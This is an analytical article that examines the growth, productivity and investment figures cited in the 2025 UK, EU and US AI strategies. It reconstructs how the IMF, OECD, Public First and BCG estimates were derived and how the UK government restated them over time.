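# The growth, productivity and investment figures behind opportunity-first AI policy in 2025

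## The 2025 strategies and the kinds of economic figure they used

In 2025 the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States each published a strategy for artificial intelligence that put economic growth first. The main aim of opportunity-first AI policy is to speed up AI investment and adoption, with safety as a supporting condition. The strategies still covered safety, but mostly as something that makes AI easier to adopt. The strategies and the politicians who launched them also used economic figures from international institutions, consultancies, government analysts and the companies planning to build the data centres. These figures measure quite different things, and speeches and press releases give readers little help in telling them apart.

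### The documents, September 2024 to July 2025

The sequence starts with Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), usually called the Draghi report. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), asked Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, for a personal view of how the EU could compete. The report came out on 9 September 2024 and covers AI alongside many other subjects, including energy prices, defence and capital markets. Its main concern is labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked or per worker. By Draghi's figures the EU had caught up to 95% of the American level by 1995 and has since fallen below 80%, mainly because Europe made poor use of the internet. Draghi saw AI as a second chance. He wanted established industries such as carmaking and pharmaceuticals to adopt it quickly,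 and complained that the EU had around 100 laws aimed at technology. He called estimates of how much AI would add to productivity across the economy "still uncertain".

The British plan took less time to prepare. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of ambitious research. Kyle announced it to MPs on 13 January 2025, in UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The plan makes 50 recommendations, including faster planning approval for data centres, a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030 and much wider use of AI in public services. The government accepted all of them the same day. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing, in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in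 favour of AI opportunities* (2025), noted that the government hedged on two of them, a licensed set of British media for training AI and visas for foreign graduates.

Taylor Wessing also reported that the government described the plan as less about safety and more about productivity, growth and cheaper public services. Clifford (2025), in *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, did recommend that the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, keep growing. But Clifford valued safety work and regulation partly because they can "drive innovation and economic growth", and wanted every regulator to publish a yearly account of the AI-driven growth it had enabled. If that failed, Clifford wrote, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could override a sector's ordinary rules to license AI products for trial.

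Clifford's case rests on an argument about uncertainty. If AI progress slows, he reasons, the UK still gains from using today's systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, only countries with a stake in advanced AI will help to shape the technology. The danger of investing too little therefore looks much greater than the danger of investing too much, which makes the investment an "asymmetric bet". He presents this as a judgement and puts no numbers on either risk.

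The Commission responded to the Draghi report on 29 January 2025 with the Competitiveness Compass, a programme for its next five years. The Compass is a "Communication", which, as European Movement Ireland explains, sets a direction for future policy and usually has no legal force. AI was one of its priorities, and von der Leyen told reporters that "only 13% of our companies use AI", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission unveils 'competitiveness compass' in response to Draghi report*.

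The European Commission's more detailed *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) followed on 9 April. It covers computing infrastructure, data, AI adoption in important industries, skills, and help for firms in complying with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The Commission wanted up to five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The term "opportunity-first" fits this plan less well than the British one. The Commission counted the AI Act among Europe's strengths because, in its view, a single set of safety rules across a large market makes AI trustworthy and spares companies from dealing with differing national laws. The plan proposed making the Act easier to follow but did not suggest that the law itself was a mistake.

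The American plan came last. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) dates it to 23 July 2025 and describes its main theme as a race with China. President Trump had ordered it during his first days back in office. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser, signed the introduction. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but gives no growth forecast or other figure for these economic gains.

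In Washington, opportunity-first policy meant removing obstacles to AI. The White House told agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI regulation when deciding where to send AI-related federal money. It blamed the gap between what AI could do and what it was doing more on slow adoption in large organisations than on any shortage of AI tools, and called for a "try-first" culture. The White House plan also funds research into how AI models work inside and how to control them. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plain-text copy kept by the policy archive AGORA, justifies this research as a way to make more uses of AI possible, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

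### Level effects and growth effects

Two of the four kinds of figure in this debate describe the size of the economy, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. A GDP level effect is the percentage by which the economy ends up larger than it would have been without AI. A growth effect is the number of percentage points AI adds to the economy's annual growth rate.

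Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units a year and in ten years would still produce 1,000 without AI, but 1,100 with it. Two economists could report this same effect with different figures. One could say that AI makes the economy 10 percent larger after ten years. The other could say that AI adds about 1 percentage point to growth each year, because going from 1,000 to 1,100 over a decade takes steady growth of 0.96 percent a year.

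The same holds if the economy was going to grow anyway. It would reach 1,161 units after ten years at 1.5 percent a year without AI, and 1,280 at 2.5 percent a year with AI, which is again about 10 percent more.

The two figures are easy to confuse because newspapers write "percent" after both. A reader who mistakes the 10 percent for a yearly growth rate will expect 2,594 units at the end of the decade, while one who mistakes the 1 point for the whole gain will expect 1,010.

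The stated period matters too. If the boost to growth stops after year ten, the economy stays about 10 percent larger than it would have been. If the extra percentage point lasts another decade, the gap reaches 22 percent. A growth effect with no end date is therefore a much bolder claim than it looks, and a level effect is close to meaningless unless it has a date.

Converting percentages into money adds more confusion. The table uses the invented economy with exactly 1 extra percentage point of growth a year and no other growth, so output reaches 1,105 units in year ten. Each row accurately describes that same gain.

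| What is quoted | Units |
|---|---|
| Extra output in the first year | 10 |
| Average extra output per year over the decade | 57 |
| Extra output in the tenth year | 105 |
| Extra output over the decade, added together | 567 |

The British government's launch-day press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. It converts this into gains of up to £47 billion a year, averaged over a decade. Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* gives a figure of £400 billion "by 2030", but that wording doesn't make clear whether the figure is the extra output in 2030 alone or the total gained up to then.

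The Draghi report cites simulations by the European Commission and the IMF's research department, which found that a large, sustained rise in investment would increase EU output by around 6 percent within 15 years. This is a level effect, equivalent to roughly 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year if spread evenly.

### Productivity, and what has to be paid for

Many of the estimates are for productivity rather than GDP. The two grow at the same rate only if the total number of hours people work stays the same. The EU's labour productivity has grown by 0.7 percent a year since 2015. Draghi calculates that continued growth at this rate would only be enough to keep GDP constant until 2050, because the workforce is ageing and, by 2040, will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year.

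Labour productivity can rise in two main ways. Capital deepening is growth that comes from giving each worker more equipment, which somebody has to pay for. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output that more labour or more capital cannot explain, and economists use it as a measure of efficiency and technology. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the usual accounting is:

growth in labour productivity ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

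Suppose 100 workers in the invented economy make 10 units each, and AI raises that to 11. If the software lets them work faster with the equipment they already have, total factor productivity rises by 10 percent, and nearly all of the 100 extra units are a net gain. Alternatively, employers might buy more machines without changing how people work. If capital's share of income is one third, a common rough figure, equipment per worker has to grow by about a third to get the same 10 percent. Labour productivity rises equally in both cases. In the second, however, a good part of the extra output goes to the people who financed the machines and to replacing worn-out equipment, so households gain less than the headline figure suggests.

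AI plausibly adds to both capital and TFP. A data centre is capital, while a clerk who finishes a report in half the time on an old laptop is closer to a TFP gain. The split matters when someone wants to spend the gain. Draghi estimates that if the level of TFP rose by 2 percent within ten years, the effect on public budgets could cover up to a third of the government spending that the report's investment plan requires. A 2 percent rise in labour productivity that came from buying extra machines with borrowed money would not have the same effect. TFP is also a residual, the part left over after statisticians have counted labour and capital, so it includes any errors in counting either.

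### Savings and pledges

The third kind of figure estimates how much a government could save, in money or in the value of staff time, if public bodies used technology better. The best-known British example comes from the UK government's *State of digital government review*, which put the "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" of fully digitising public services at over £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 percent of public sector spending. This figure combines savings with productivity benefits, which affect a budget differently. If software frees staff time in a tax office, the government saves cash only if the office then employs fewer people or buys less. Otherwise the public gets more or better service for the same money, which is valuable but doesn't free funds for other spending.

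A government saving also cannot simply be added to a GDP figure. Suppose the government of the invented economy spends 400 units and AI saves it 5 percent, or 20 units. An economist who forecast a gain of 100 units across the whole economy has probably already counted more productive civil servants, so adding the 20 would count them twice.

The fourth kind, an investment pledge, is a sum that a company or government says it will spend, before it has committed the money or built the project. When the money is spent, it raises that year's GDP by the amount that doesn't go on imports. If a company in the invented economy spends 10 units on a data centre, including 5 on foreign chips, domestic output rises by 5. The pledge is a cost to whoever makes it, and its size doesn't show whether the data centre will make anyone more productive.

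The investment figures differ in how firmly the money was promised. The UK government announced that three companies had "committed" £14 billion to the UK, but further down the same press release it wrote that the largest of them, Vantage Data Centres, "plans to invest" over £12 billion of it. The European Commission's headline figure is the €200 billion that its InvestAI initiative is to "mobilise", which includes private money the Commission hopes to attract. Draghi's €750 to 800 billion a year is an estimate of how much extra investment the EU needs, not a pledge.

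### Three questions for any figure

A figure from a company that sells AI, or from a consultancy working for one, can still be right, but the company had an interest in a large answer and may have chosen the question. The result usually depends mostly on assumptions, especially about how many firms adopt AI, how quickly, and how much each one gains. The details people usually drop when they quote a figure are its conditions, such as an "if", an "up to", the number of years, or the fact that the estimate was about something broader than AI.

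The Commission and the IMF produced Draghi's 6 percent using multi-country economic models. They assumed a sustained increase in investment of around 5 percent of GDP, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the postwar Marshall Plan. In the Commission's model, financial markets alone would supply the private share of that money only if the cost of capital fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Draghi thought better capital markets would probably achieve a much smaller fall, and concluded that governments would have to subsidise private investors as well as invest themselves. The money would go to decarbonisation and defence as well as digital technology, so the 6 percent is not an estimate of what Europe would gain from adopting AI.

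## The IMF estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year and the UK's £47 billion

The figure of 1.5 percentage points in the British government's launch-day press release comes from a two-page box in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2024. Marina Tavares, an IMF economist, wrote Box 3.3 for a chapter by Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024) on why world growth has slowed since the 2008 financial crisis. Tavares expected AI to raise British productivity by 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year, so the government quoted the top of her range. Her range for the world was much lower, at 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year over a decade.

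Tavares attributed the British range to the country's digital infrastructure, skilled workforce, regulation and capacity for innovation. Many poorer countries could expect less than half as much, mainly because a smaller share of their workers have jobs that AI is likely to help with. Such jobs employ 27 percent of workers in advanced economies, 16 percent in emerging markets and 8 percent in low-income countries.

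The British range comes from a model, and none of these estimates came from measuring firms that already use AI. The model has two scenarios. In one, AI makes certain occupations more valuable, and output ends up almost 10 percent higher. In the other, AI also raises productivity more broadly, and output ends up 16 percent higher, with TFP up almost 4 percent. The output gains are changes in the level of GDP between the economy's "steady state" before AI and its steady state afterwards. A steady state is the condition the economy settles into once everyone has adjusted. Tavares added that the gains come mainly in the first decade of the change.

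### How the model produces a gain

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, set out the model in full a year after the box appeared. It is a task-based model, which splits each occupation into tasks. Before AI, machines and software can do some of those tasks and people do the rest. AI raises the share that machines can do. In the basic version, capital is always cheaper than labour wherever it can do the job, so firms hand over every task they can. The results first appeared in an IMF staff note of January 2024, *Gen-AI*, in which Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) also assumed that firms adopt AI "at its maximum potential".

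The results depend mostly on two assumptions. The economists assumed that a newly automated task cost 1.3 times as much when a person did it, and that AI will move 5.5 percentage points of national income from labour to capital. The natural logarithm of 1.3 is 0.26, and multiplying it by 5.5 percent of the economy's tasks gives 1.4 percent, the TFP gain Rockall and colleagues reported for the basic version. Output in that version rises by 10.6 percent. Nearly all of the difference between the output and TFP gains is capital deepening, because firms have to buy a lot of computers and software to take over the work.

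The 5.5 points are the fall in labour's share of British income between 1980 and 2014, when firms were automating routine work. Rockall and colleagues wrote that nobody knows what the figure for AI will be, and used the earlier one to compare the two technologies. So even the lower end of the IMF's range assumes that AI will eventually matter about as much as those 34 years of automation did.

The economists chose the UK because it is highly exposed to AI and has unusually good data on what households own. They needed those data because they were mainly studying inequality, and forecasting British growth had little to do with their choice. They used a survey of 28,588 workers in 14,780 households to work out who would gain if AI raised the return on shares and other assets.

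Wages show why ownership matters so much. In the model, a worker's wage is proportional to:

(1 − α) × Y

Here α is the share of the occupation's tasks that capital performs and Y is the output of the whole economy. AI reduces wages by raising α and increases them by raising Y. In the basic version, these effects nearly cancel out on average, so output rises by 10.6 percent but average wages rise by only 0.2 percent.

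### An input that came to look like a result

The January 2024 staff note had three scenarios, and AI displaces the same amount of labour in each. The first two differ in how strongly AI supports the occupations it complements, and output rises by almost 10 percent in both. For the third, Cazzaniga and colleagues added a general productivity boost, calibrated "to generate close to a 1.5 percentage point increase" in annual productivity growth during the first ten years after adoption.

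The 1.5 points were an assumption of the model rather than a result. The economists picked the value because it was at the lower end of what studies of individual firms suggested, relying on a 2023 discussion of those studies by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. This was a legitimate choice, because a researcher who wants to know who gains if productivity rises by 1.5 points a year has to assume that rise. But by April the box in Li and colleagues presented 0.9 to 1.5 percent as the gains to be "expected", without mentioning the target, so a reader who started with the box would reasonably take the top figure for a finding.

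The box gives no formula linking the level effects to the annual figures, but both ends of the annual range match the two scenarios' gains spread evenly over ten years. A 16 percent rise in output over a decade is 1.5 percent a year, since the tenth root of 1.16 is about 1.015. A gain of "almost 10 percent", taken as 9.6 percent, is 0.9 percent a year. Output and labour productivity grow at the same rate here because hours worked do not change in the model.

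The published 16 percent rise in output doesn't fit another possible reading, in which the 1.5 points come on top of the gain of almost 10 percent. Output would then rise by about 28 percent.

Only about 0.4 points a year of the top figure is a gain in efficiency, from a TFP rise of almost 4 percent over ten years. The remaining 1.1 points come from capital deepening. If capital's share of income were fixed at one third, each worker would need nearly 40 percent more capital to produce that much growth over the decade. This is only a rough guide, because the share rises in the model. The headline figure does not account for the cost of the additional capital.

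The estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year also depends on the judgement that most of the adjustment happens within a decade. Rockall and colleagues measured their changes from 2014 to 2048, the same length of time as their earlier wave of automation. A gain of 16 percent over those 34 years would add only 0.4 points a year. In the staff note, that decade starts when AI is adopted, not in a calendar year such as 2025.

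### Later IMF estimates for the UK

The 2025 working paper doesn't reproduce the 16 percent in its main results. In the closest scenario, where AI complements some workers and also raises productivity across the board, output rises by 12.2 percent. Rockall and colleagues then built an extended version in which firms adopt AI only where it is profitable. In that version, output rises by 20.7 percent, and capital's share of income rises by 10.2 points instead of 5.5. The increases are larger because AI is good at tasks that highly paid workers do, so firms have more to save and automate more.

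The output result supports the larger figures. But TFP rises by only 1.7 percent in the extended version, less than half the earlier figure of almost 4 percent, and average wages fall by 0.5 percent.

In July 2026 the IMF published *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) as background to its regular consultation with the UK government. The paper, which Rockall co-wrote, used the extended model and found that AI would raise output by about 3 percent within five years and about 8 percent within ten. TFP would be 1.4 percent higher after ten years. Spread evenly over the decade, the 8 percent adds just under 0.8 points a year to growth, about half the figure the UK government had been quoting.

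The table compares the IMF estimates. The last column divides each gain evenly over the stated period, although in the model more of the gain would come early.

| Estimate for the UK | Output | TFP | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, first two scenarios | almost 10% | small rise | mostly 10 years | 0.9 |
| Cazzaniga and colleagues, top scenario | 16% | almost 4% | mostly 10 years | 1.5 |
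| Rockall and colleagues, basic version | 10.6% | 1.4% | 34 years | 0.3 |
| Rockall and colleagues, extended version | 20.7% | 1.7% | 34 years | 0.6 |
| Bellon and colleagues, baseline | about 8% | 1.4% | 10 years | 0.8 |

The 2026 baseline is cautious in only some respects. Bellon and colleagues assumed that the government has already dealt with the UK's slow planning system, high energy costs and shortage of finance for growing firms. They also assumed that AI keeps getting cheaper and spreads twice as fast as earlier automation. The extra output could also overstate the UK's own gain, since British firms will buy many of their AI services from foreign companies.

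As an input, Bellon and colleagues used a long-run rise in capital's share of about 10 points, which they described as in line with the rise between 1980 and 2014. But the earlier staff note and 2025 working paper both put the rise in those years at 5.5 points. Ten points is roughly the extended model's prediction for AI. The difference matters because the amount of capital deepening, and so most of the output gain, depends on how much capital's share rises.

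There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. It assumes a cost saving of 27 percent per task, the average from experiments published in 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. The model leaves out new products and industries, and Bellon and colleagues noted that AI might speed up research itself. They also calculated that clearer regulation would add 1.7 points to the ten-year output gain, that more AI specialists would add 1.6 points, and that the two together would raise the gain by two thirds. That would bring it to about 13 percent, which is still below 16 percent.

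The scenarios are meant to illustrate what different policies could do, not to serve as a forecast. In its forecasts, the IMF adds gains from AI gradually, as evidence of them appears.

### Rebuilding the £47 billion

In its January 2025 press release, the UK government converted the 1.5 percentage points into a gain of up to £47 billion a year, averaged over ten years. It did not show its calculation there, so the one below is a reconstruction.

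The calculation starts from gross value added (GVA), which is GDP before adding taxes and subtracting subsidies on products. UK GVA was £2,568 billion in 2024. In March 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, forecast growth averaging about 1.7 percent a year up to 2030. If GVA kept growing at that rate, it would reach about £3,040 billion in 2034. With an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth every year, it would reach about £3,520 billion. The first row below is 1.5 percent of GVA in 2024, and the others come from comparing these two paths.

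| What the sum could mean | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Extra output in the first year | 39 |
| Extra output in the tenth year, divided by ten | 48 |
| Average extra output per year over the decade | 245 |
| Extra output in the tenth year | 479 |
| Extra output over the decade, added together | 2,450 |

Only the second row comes close to £47 billion. That figure is also 1.5 percent of £3,130 billion, a plausible size for the British economy in an average year of the decade, given some growth and a slightly broader measure of output. On either calculation, £47 billion seems to be the amount added each year. The economy would be £47 billion larger after one year, £94 billion larger after two, and about £470 billion larger after ten.

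Most people would read "an average £47 billion" a year as the average amount by which output exceeds what it would otherwise have been. On the government's own assumptions, that average is about £245 billion, so the press release appears to have understated its estimate by a factor of five. Taken literally, the £47 billion implies a growth effect of only about 0.3 percentage points a year, not 1.5.

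This was probably a careless description of a reasonable calculation, but it makes the figure close to useless for comparison. A minister who compared £47 billion a year with the annual cost of a programme would be counting only a fraction of the claimed benefit. That benefit, however, assumes the most optimistic IMF scenario, with adoption starting at once. On the IMF's split between efficiency and capital, only about £12 billion of each £47 billion increase would be a TFP gain. The rest would come from investment such as the £14 billion of data-centre pledges in the same press release.

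### How the conditions changed

Ministers had used the IMF estimate more carefully before. The UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, the announcement of 26 July 2024 that Matt Clifford would write the plan, said the effect depended on how AI developed and spread, and that "realisation could be gradual". It said the UK "could ultimately see" gains of up to 1.5 percent annually. Peter Kyle gave MPs the same sentence in a written statement.

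The January 2025 announcement omitted the words "gradual" and "ultimately". It said AI could boost productivity "by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if the country "fully embraced" it. That condition fairly summarises the model's assumption of maximum adoption. But the omitted words had indicated the timing, and without them readers could more easily assume that the gain would begin immediately and arrive in equal yearly amounts. Both announcements left out the lower end of the range, 0.9 percentage points.

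The January press release also introduced the estimate with the claim that AI could put "more money in the pockets of working people". The research supports this only in part. In the staff note's top scenario, incomes rise for every group, from 2 percent for low earners to almost 14 percent for high earners, though these figures include income from assets as well as pay. In the second scenario, low earners' incomes fall by 2 percent even though output still rises by almost 10 percent. In the 2025 working paper, average wages change by between −0.5 and 1.6 percent, depending on the version.

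*Business* (Livermore, 2025), a written answer to the House of Lords on 8 July, cited the IMF figure of up to 1.5 points, "if we embrace it fully and safely". Lord Livermore, the financial secretary to the Treasury, was responding to a question about what assessment the government had made of AI's effect on growth. The safety condition was new and doesn't come from the model, which works through displaced labour, complemented labour and higher productivity, and includes no harms that safety measures could prevent. The reply didn't mention any estimate of the government's own.

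Unlike the publicity around it, Clifford's plan does not use the 1.5 points or the £47 billion in its opening argument or its chapters on infrastructure and adoption. Its figure for the gains from adoption is £400 billion by 2030, which comes from another source. Journalists and MPs who read the press release and the plan on the same day therefore had two sums for the economic benefits of AI, one more than eight times the other, with no explanation of how they were related.

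### The switch to OECD figures

By January 2026 the government had switched from the IMF's estimate to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a programme to train 10 million workers, cites the OECD's June 2025 estimate that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth for ten years. The size of the gain depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and whether they get software that makes it more useful. The government converted this range into £55 billion to £140 billion of extra GVA in 2030. It didn't explain why it had changed source. Its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* also uses OECD estimates for the economic benefits, but still uses the IMF's work on which jobs AI is likely to help.

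This time officials published their method. For the middle scenario, they compounded the OECD's growth effect of 0.97 percentage points a year over ten years, which gives a productivity gain of 10.1 percent in 2034. They then assumed that adoption grows at a constant rate from 5 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2034. Adoption would therefore reach 19.2 percent in 2030, which is 40.8 percent of its 2034 level, so they counted 40.8 percent of the productivity gain. This comes to 4.1 percent of a forecast GVA of £2,840 billion, or £117 billion. The same steps reproduce the £55 billion figure for the OECD's slow scenario and the £140 billion figure for its rapid scenario.

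Because the steps are published, readers can find the weak ones. The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the adoption curve. If adoption rose from 5 to 47 percent in a straight line, the middle estimate for 2030 would be about £185 billion. The formula also produces a gain of about £28 billion in 2024, because some firms had already adopted AI by then. Recorded GVA for 2024 already includes any gains those firms had made, so the method counts some of the benefit twice.

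The officials' baseline could have a similar problem. They treated the OBR's March 2025 growth forecasts as the path of the economy without any new gains from AI. Adding the OECD's gains would double-count any AI gains the OBR had already included in its view of productivity. The explainer does not adjust for this, though the officials called their result "highly uncertain".

The old and new headlines are hard to compare because the government changed both its source and its method. The next table applies both methods to both sources, using the GVA figures above. The 2025 method is the reconstruction of the £47 billion. Applying the 2026 method to the IMF's figure also requires an adoption curve, so the table uses the OECD's rapid adoption curve.

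| Growth effect | 2025 method: tenth-year gain divided by ten | 2026 method: extra output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 1.5 points | £48 billion | £169 billion |
| OECD rapid, 1.27 points | £40 billion | £140 billion |
| OECD middle, 0.97 points | £30 billion | £117 billion |
| OECD slow, 0.39 points | £12 billion | £55 billion |

The top headline figure nearly tripled, from £47 billion to £140 billion, while the growth effect it is based on fell from 1.5 percentage points to 1.3. Under the 2025 method, the 8 percent that Bellon and colleagues found would come to about £24 billion.

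The new range is still the better basis for policy, because it includes a lower figure and ties each figure to a stated rate of adoption. The UK government quoted only the top figure, "up to £140 billion in annual economic output", in a press release for the training programme. Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), published on 8 June, gave both ends and conceded that intensive use of AI across the economy "remains some way off", citing evidence that included the OBR's briefing paper on forecasting productivity.

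## The UK's £400 billion adoption figure and £45 billion public sector saving

In January 2025 British ministers and their advisers also relied on two figures, £400 billion from wider use of AI across the economy and £45 billion a year from modernising public services. Google paid for the research behind the £400 billion figure. Civil servants produced the £45 billion figure with support from Bain & Company, a management consultancy.

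### Where the £400 billion comes from

Clifford used the figure to open a section on what stops private companies adopting AI. He wrote that adoption could grow the economy "by an additional £400 billion by 2030" through innovation and higher productivity at work. His footnote credits Public First, a policy and polling consultancy, and gives the date as 2024. But the research dates from at least July 2023, when Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) was already in the news, eighteen months before Clifford's plan. The later date may come from the consultancy's web page about the report, which Bezalel (2024) posted under the same title in April 2024.

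Google commissioned the report, most of which covers the value of Google's existing products, such as Search, Maps and advertising. Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google's business in the UK and Ireland, called the £400 billion "an untapped potential" in the foreword. Public First wrote that Google had supplied no extra data and did not endorse the estimates.

Public First used a task-based model for the calculation. It started with O*NET, an American database that divides about 800 occupations into 17,000 tasks, and had a large language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time each task takes by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by importance and frequency, worked out how much of each occupation AI could automate, and grouped the results using American employment and wages. After matching American occupations to British ones, it assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years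 to have its full effect, as earlier general-purpose technologies had.

The weakest step is the language model's judgement of which tasks software can speed up, because its answers are guesses until somebody tries the tasks. Public First cited experiments in which programmers became 55 percent more productive and customer support agents resolved cases 14 percent faster. The second result is far short of halving the time. None of the steps Public First listed subtracts what firms pay for AI, or the output lost while displaced workers look for new jobs. In *Google*, a news report on the launch, Ebrahimi (2023) pointed out that the estimate left out the effects on some jobs and businesses.

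Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023) was a little more careful than the British plan. It said AI could create the £400 billion "under the right conditions". Google later found that two thirds of British workers had never used generative AI in their jobs, and warned that the country would get only half of the £400 billion unless that changed (reported in Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*).

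### A yearly sum or a running total

Public First's phrase, "over £400 billion in value for the UK economy by 2030", is as ambiguous as Clifford's wording. It probably refers to an increase in annual output, because Public First called the sum equivalent to annual growth of 2.6 percent. British GVA was £2,568 billion in 2024. If AI added 2.6 percent to it each year, annual output would be about £430 billion higher after six years, and the gains over all six years would total about £1.5 trillion. For the running total to reach only £400 billion, AI would have to add about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year.

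So the £400 billion is probably a yearly sum. But Public First may have meant the economy's whole growth rate, including growth that would have happened without AI. In that case, AI's own contribution could be under 1 percentage point, and the £400 billion would fit a running total. However, when Public First used a very similar method for Microsoft, it explicitly described an increase in the size of GDP, which supports the yearly reading.

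The tax figures in the Google report don't resolve the question, and they are inconsistent with each other. Public First expected the £400 billion to bring in £200 billion for public services. Elsewhere in the report, it calculated that if Britain had kept growing at its earlier pace, the economy would have been 16 percent larger, which is also roughly £400 billion, and public services would have had a little over £150 billion more.

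Taken as a yearly sum, £400 billion is far above the range of £55 billion to £140 billion for 2030 that the British government adopted in January 2026, using OECD research. It would require output in 2030 to be about 14 percent above the OBR's forecast. If the gains started only when Clifford published his plan, AI would have to add around 2.7 percentage points to growth in each of the next five years, compared with 1.5 at the top of the IMF's range.

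If the £400 billion is a running total over those five years, it would require about 1 percentage point a year, which is within the OECD's range. A civil servant using the figure for planning would therefore have needed to know whether it was a running total.

### Microsoft's £550 billion and BCG's £1 trillion

*Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, which Microsoft commissioned from Public First, put the gain from AI at £550 billion by 2035, or 2 percent a year. The £550 billion is clearly extra yearly output, because an economy of £2,568 billion that grew by an extra 2 percent a year would be about £560 billion larger after ten years.

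Public First again used a language model, this time GPT-4, to classify the 17,000 tasks, and told it to reason step by step before giving each answer. Public First added up the results using British wages. It assumed that AI would take about 20 years from 2022 to spread through the economy, the slow end of its earlier range, and that adoption would follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then levelling off. If AI took five years longer to spread, the gain in 2035 would be over £150 billion smaller.

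This slower timetable is hard to reconcile with the £400 billion in the Google report. If the S-curve rises from 1 percent of the full effect in 2022 to 99 percent in 2042, a gain of £550 billion in 2035 implies only about £200 billion in 2030, half the Google figure. The curve's shape is a guess, but it reproduces the cost of a five-year delay fairly well, at about £170 billion.

BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, published a different kind of estimate in 2026. BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* gives a range of £400 billion to £1 trillion, added up over the decade to 2036. Its formula for each sector of the economy is:

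gain in TFP = gain per worker using AI × share of the work AI can affect × rise in the share of firms using AI

BCG weights the sectors by size, then divides the total by 0.57, labour's share of income in work exposed to AI, to turn TFP into labour productivity. If AI makes its users 15 percent more productive, can affect a fifth of the work, and spreads to another 68 percent of firms, TFP rises by 2 percent and labour productivity by 3.6 percent. The extra 1.6 percentage points come from capital deepening. If BCG had used the more conventional labour share of 0.67, its productivity gains would be about 15 percent smaller.

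The table makes these estimates comparable. The yearly sums for BCG are reconstructed from its estimated growth effects, again using the 2024 economy.

| Estimate | Headline | Extra output a year, by the end date | Share of 2024 GVA | Growth effect, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Google | £400 billion by 2030 | probably £400 billion | 16% | 2.6 |
| Public First for Microsoft | £550 billion by 2035 | £550 billion | 21% | 2.0 |
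| BCG, low | £400 billion over a decade | about £80 billion | 3% | 0.3 |
| BCG, high | £1 trillion over a decade | about £210 billion | 8% | 0.8 |

BCG's low scenario and the Google report both have a headline figure of £400 billion, but the yearly gain behind BCG's figure is about a fifth of the gain behind Google's. The £1 trillion figure sounds like the boldest of the four claims, but it is less than half of Public First's forecast for Microsoft.

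### The case for research that companies pay for

Clifford had some good reasons to use a figure like this. Governments often need an estimate before academics or international bodies produce one for their country, and the OECD's British figures came out five months after his plan. Consultancies can also draw on client work that academic economists don't see. BCG used more than 175 sources, including randomised trials and its own cases. Its methods are also used outside consulting. Academic economists had already used language models to score tasks, and BCG's formula closely follows the OECD's.

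Although BCG has an interest in selling AI, its range for the UK is lower than the OECD's, partly because it counted only what AI could already do in 2026. BCG described its result as what the country could gain if firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted the internet, and warned that it was "not a GDP forecast".

A model of this kind involves dozens of small choices, and the sponsor benefits when they consistently raise the estimate. When a source gave a range of productivity gains, BCG used the upper limit. It also counted every hour saved as an hour of extra production, as other researchers in the field do, although workers will spend some of that time checking the AI's work or doing nothing productive.

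BCG's starting point for adoption matters more. It assumed that 8 percent of firms used AI in 2026 and that about 76 percent would by 2036. The 8 percent comes from an official survey and counts only firms that process data with machine learning. About 35 percent of firms in the same survey used AI of some kind. BCG preferred the narrow measure because it thought productivity gains come from AI built into a firm's operations. That is reasonable for its ambitious scenarios, but the low scenario is about off-the-shelf tools such as writing assistants, which many of the 35 percent presumably had already. Starting from 35 percent and changing nothing else would cut the estimated gains by about 40 percent.

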